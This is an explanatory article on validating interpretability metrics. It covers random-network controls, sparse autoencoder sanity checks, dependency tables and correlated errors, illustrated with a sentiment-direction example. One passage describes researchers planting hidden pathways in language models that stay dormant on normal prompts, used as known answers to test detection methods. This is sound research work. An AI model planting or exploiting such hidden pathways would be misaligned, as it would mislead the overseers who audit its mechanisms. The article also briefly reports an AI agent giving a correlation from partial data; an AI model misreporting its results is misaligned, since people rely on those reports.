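- The model normally continues positive reviews with "good" and negative ones with "bad". When the researcher deletes the direction from the activations, the logit difference between the two words shrinks by 60%.

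Before counting these as three confirmations, the researcher can write down what each one depends on.

| | Probe | CKA | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The model | The model and a second one | The model |
| Inputs | The 1,000 reviews | The 1,000 reviews | The 1,000 reviews |
| Labels | Star ratings | None | Star ratings, through the probe |
| Layer | The one where the probe did best | The probe's layer | The probe's layer |
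| Direction | Learned from the labels | None | The probe's direction |
| Supposed to measure | Whether the layer represents sentiment | Whether two models represent sentiment alike | Whether sentiment drives the output |
| Actually measures | Whether a linear classifier can predict the ratings | Whether two models arrange the reviews alike | Whether deleting the direction changes the output |

The last two rows follow Mechanistic Validity's Criterion M6 (*Construct Coverage*), which requires researchers to state the gap between what a metric nominally measures and what it actually measures.

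In this case the gap is largest for CKA, which uses neither the labels nor the direction, so a score of 0.85 could come from the length or subject of the reviews. The ablation depends on the probe because it deletes whatever the probe found. If the probe picked up the wrong property, the ablation measures the effect of that property.

Metrics that all examine the same network can never be fully independent, but their agreement is still good evidence if they rarely pass the same false claims. A claim about one network can only be tested on that network, so using the same network is a serious flaw only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about language models in general. In that case, the tests have to be repeated on other models.

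### Choosing the next test

The researcher then lists rival explanations that would produce all three results:

- Wording: the direction tracks words such as "wonderful" and "dull", however the review uses them.
- Genre: horror films have worse ratings in this dataset. The direction tracks the genre, and the model uses the genre to guess the verdict.
- Damage: the model does not use the direction, but deleting it puts the activations into an unusual state that disrupts the output.

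Suppose the researcher gives the original claim a probability of 40%, and the rival explanations 35% for wording, 15% for genre and 10% for damage. Suppose also that the claim has a 10% chance of passing a test if one of the rivals the test is designed to rule out is true, and a 90% chance otherwise. The researcher can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the value of each possible next test.

| Next test | Rivals it could rule out | Probability of the claim after a pass |
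|---|---|---|
| Compute RSA as well as CKA | None | 40% |
| Check that deleting random directions of equal variance has less effect | Damage | 44% |
| Repeat the probe and ablation on reviews balanced by genre | Genre | 46% |
| Repeat them on pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" | Wording and genre | 72% |

The last test is by far the best because both reviews in a pair concern the same film and contain the same words, so neither wording nor genre can distinguish them. If the claim fails this test, its probability drops to 8%. If it passes, the natural next test is the random directions, and passing that too would raise the probability to 86%.

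The ranking depends on the starting probabilities. If damage had a probability of 35% and wording 10%, the random directions would be the better choice, raising the claim's probability to 58%, compared with 51% for the pairs. These figures also assign no probability to explanations that nobody has thought of.

### Running the metrics on untrained networks

A negative control is a case where there is nothing to find. If the metrics give passing scores there too, their agreement on the original case is suspect, even if nobody knows why they agree. The most common negative control in interpretability is a copy of the network with random weights.

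*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should use such controls routinely. In the 2009 study behind the title, the signs of emotion in the salmon appeared because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. For interpretability, the paper proposes running the full analysis on $B$ random copies of the network. If $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ the score for copy $b$, the p-value is

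$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

One of the paper's experiments used linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The wording explanation of the sentiment example predicts this, since a random network still receives the words and passes on information about them. The trained model's advantage did grow in later layers. Discussing a similar test on parts of speech, the paper also warns that the layers may still contain the information, even though the probe gives no evidence that training put it there.

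Trained networks sometimes pass this test. In the experiment on parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

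A random network is a poor control for the ablation in the sentiment example. It doesn't tend to continue positive reviews with "good", so the ablation has no behaviour to remove. A better control would use the trained model and delete the direction found by a probe trained on shuffled ratings.

Testing random networks also won't catch every kind of false convergence. A probe can confuse genre with sentiment only if the network has learned to recognise horror films, so the genre explanation could still be right even if no random network passes all the metrics. With only 100 random networks, the true rate of joint passes could still be as high as 3% even if none of them passes.

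### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The most detailed evidence from random networks concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained word embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

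For each of 100 units sampled from each autoencoder, a language model described what activated the unit, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also similar for trained and random models. Good scores on both kinds of metric could therefore have come from a random network.

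Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct words each unit responded to. Units in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few.

Heap and colleagues themselves qualify this result. They point out that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and that an autoencoder may describe that computation correctly. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models, and they cite earlier work in which trained one-layer language models and chess models scored clearly better than random ones.

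Other metrics separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia-1B with a random version. The trained model scored much higher on most metrics that use labelled concepts and slightly higher on automated descriptions. It scored lower on one metric, although the paper notes that this comparison may be misleading because the probes behind it are much less accurate on random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the individual dimensions of three untrained language models, and found none in two of them and 11 in the third. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a measure of the geometry of an autoencoder's directions was above its floor in all ten layers of a trained model, but within 1% of the floor for a random copy. That result comes from a single pair of models.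 Because results differ between metrics, researchers need to run the control on each one they plan to use.

A related control keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to those values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones on four metrics:

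| Metric | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from single units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came mostly from a version that was not fully random, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. That version's directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with their starting positions stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to between 0.57 and 0.62.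 Those two metrics thus detected the missing training, but predicting a concept from single units did not, since it could score 0.70 with or without trained directions.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

Negative controls only show how often metrics pass when there is nothing to find. Researchers also need known-answer cases, networks in which they have planted a mechanism themselves, to learn how often the metrics are wrong at the same time when a mechanism is present.

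Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to find those directions. In the more realistic version of the test, where some directions were much more common than others, all four reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth recovered 43%.

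*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) built whole circuits into 86 small transformers. Networks compiled from programs, like the ones Miller and colleagues used, have mostly zero weights, which makes them unlike trained networks. Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to imitate the programs. Each step of a program had its own component, and swapping that component's activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as it would in the program, while swapping any other component's activations had to leave the output unchanged.

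These networks can settle questions that circuits found by hand cannot. Earlier comparisons left it unclear which of two popular circuit-discovery methods was better, but a test on 16 of the planted networks put one clearly ahead. Geng and colleagues also took their semi-synthetic networks from this collection, so they could count the shared errors of the three faithfulness metrics there too.

Another approach is to plant a false pathway in a real language model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the study, but an intervention could switch them on by pushing the model's activations outside their usual range. After each of 1.4 million interventions, they checked whether the answer would have been different without the pathways. If so, the intervention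 had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen used DAS to train a direction on a model with easily detectable pathways, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes relied mainly on those pathways. For subject–verb agreement, the share was often much lower, at 7% or less in GPT-2 and 17% to 76% in the larger models.

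On the pronoun task, adding distance from normal activations as a second metric, and accepting only interventions that stay close, would have made things worse. By two standard measures of distance, a success through a planted pathway was usually closer to normal activations than a genuine success was, so a high success rate and a small distance would have agreed on the wrong conclusion. In a random pair of one genuine and one false success, the distance had a 21% to 46% chance of correctly identifying the false one, compared with 50% for guessing.

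Liu and Chen's own test did better than this. After the intervention, it restricts each neuron to its range on normal prompts and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. It detected false success in 82–100% of pairs when individual neurons had left their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, and its detection rate fell as low as 39% on one task.

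The known answers in the models with planted pathways also show how to interpret a negative result. In those models, the test flagged 80–94% of the false successes of the detectable kind, but at most 2.6% of the other kind. In the unmodified models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. These interventions therefore seem to avoid the detectable kind of false success, but they could still include the other kind.

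Researchers can test a metric even when they know only which of two cases should score higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) saved autoencoders at many points during training and scored each version, and some metrics fell as training went on. This test is easy to run, but a falling score is an error only if the property being measured improves with training.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

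Planted mechanisms may be easier or harder to find than those that networks learn. Geng and colleagues found that KL divergence misranked discovered circuits more often in pretrained models than in the planted networks, and concluded that the planted networks did not show the full extent of the problem. They did not attribute the difference to planting alone, because the tasks and circuits also differed.

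Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and each perform a single task. They see them as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not work on large ones. This is reasonable, but some methods could fail because of how the networks were made. Training left the networks with planted circuits with unusually small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Gupta and colleagues also report a possible sign that the planted circuits, which serve as the known answers, are not entirely correct. When they replaced activations with their averages, only components in the planted circuits affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, other components did too. They add that many researchers consider this second method, zero ablation, unreliable.

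It is also unclear what a planted circuit should resemble. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth. Liu and Chen sensibly argue that planted pathways show which errors a test can detect, but not how often those errors occur in practice. To test the sentiment claim, the researcher could train some small networks to use sentiment and others to use the rival explanations, wording or genre, then count how often the metrics confuse them.

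### Grouping metrics by correlation

When several metrics measure nearly the same property, averaging them gives that property too much weight. Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025), in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, proposed a way to prevent this. They studied dimensionality reduction, which turns data with many dimensions into a map people can look at. Dozens of techniques do this, and researchers judge the maps with three kinds of metrics. Local metrics check whether neighbours stay neighbours, cluster-level metrics check whether groups stay separate, and global metrics compare overall distances.

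A common precaution is to choose some metrics of each kind. Bae and colleagues used measured correlations instead:

1. They took 96 datasets and made 300 maps of each, using 40 techniques with varying settings.
2. They ranked the maps of each dataset by every metric, calculated Spearman's correlation between each pair of rankings, and averaged it over the datasets.
3. They grouped the metrics so that those with high correlations ended up together.
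4. From each group, they kept the metric with the highest average correlation with the rest of its group.

They settled on five groups, which did not match the three intended kinds. The largest group contained mostly local metrics, but also some cluster-level and global ones. To evaluate the method, they drew 200 sets of metrics by taking one at random from each group, and measured how much the rankings of the maps varied between sets. With five to ten metrics, the rankings varied less than when they chose metrics at random or by kind, but with four there was no significant difference.

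The result shows that a metric's intended purpose is a poor guide to which other metrics it overlaps with. The more stable rankings are not necessarily more accurate, because sets that each contain one metric from every group tend to resemble one another, which would make their rankings more stable even if the rankings were wrong.

Grouping by correlation can also discard good metrics, because accurate metrics correlate with each other. Suppose three metrics each equal the true quality plus an independent error, and each error has a quarter of the true quality's variance. These metrics correlate at 0.8, so they form one group, while a fourth metric that is pure noise forms another. If all four are rescaled to equal variance, the average of one metric from each group correlates with the true quality at only 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the average of all four.

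Bae and colleagues remove groups that contain a single metric because they treat them as outliers that could add noise. This would solve the problem here, but it could also remove the only metric that can detect an artefact that distorts all the others. Grouping metrics by how their errors correlate on cases with known answers is safer. The three good metrics would then stay separate, since their errors are independent. Where no known answers are available, a multitrait-multimethod matrix can at least help show whether metrics agree because they measure the same property or because they share a method.

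### Reporting joint errors and disagreements

Suppose the researcher tests the three sentiment metrics on 400 planted claims, half of them true. The results, again invented, might look like this:

| Passed by | False claims (of 200) | True claims (of 200) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |
| CKA | 150 | 160 | 1.1 |
| Ablation | 30 | 170 | 5.7 |
| Probe and ablation | 20 | 155 | 7.8 |
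| All three | 16 | 126 | 7.9 |
| All three, if independent | 4.5 | 122 | 27 |

A reader who saw only the first three rows might multiply their ratios and get 27. The joint count gives a ratio of about 8 for three passes and shows that CKA adds almost nothing. This estimate is rough because there are only 16 joint errors, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 13. The estimate also applies to the real model only if that model's false claims resemble the planted ones.

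The dependency table belongs in the paper too, along with every metric, layer and set of inputs the researcher tried. Papers often omit these details. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the projects. In one, an AI agent that had used only some of the examples reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but a replication gave 0.72.

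It also helps to decide in advance which results would count against the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests whether autoencoder features help match corresponding items, such as entries in two databases. Under rules fixed beforehand, the paper would keep its title if trained features were significantly better than random ones on at least 12 of 16 results, and would describe its contribution differently if the two were indistinguishable on at least 8.

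Disagreements deserve as much space as agreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Dependency tables might have exposed the difference in methods earlier.

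In the sentiment example, a disagreement could also show which part of the claim to keep. If the direction distinguishes "good, not bad" from "bad, not good" but deleting it does not change the model's answer, the researcher can still report that the layer represents sentiment. The evidence would no longer support the claim that this direction drives the output, unless further tests showed that another part of the network compensates for its loss.
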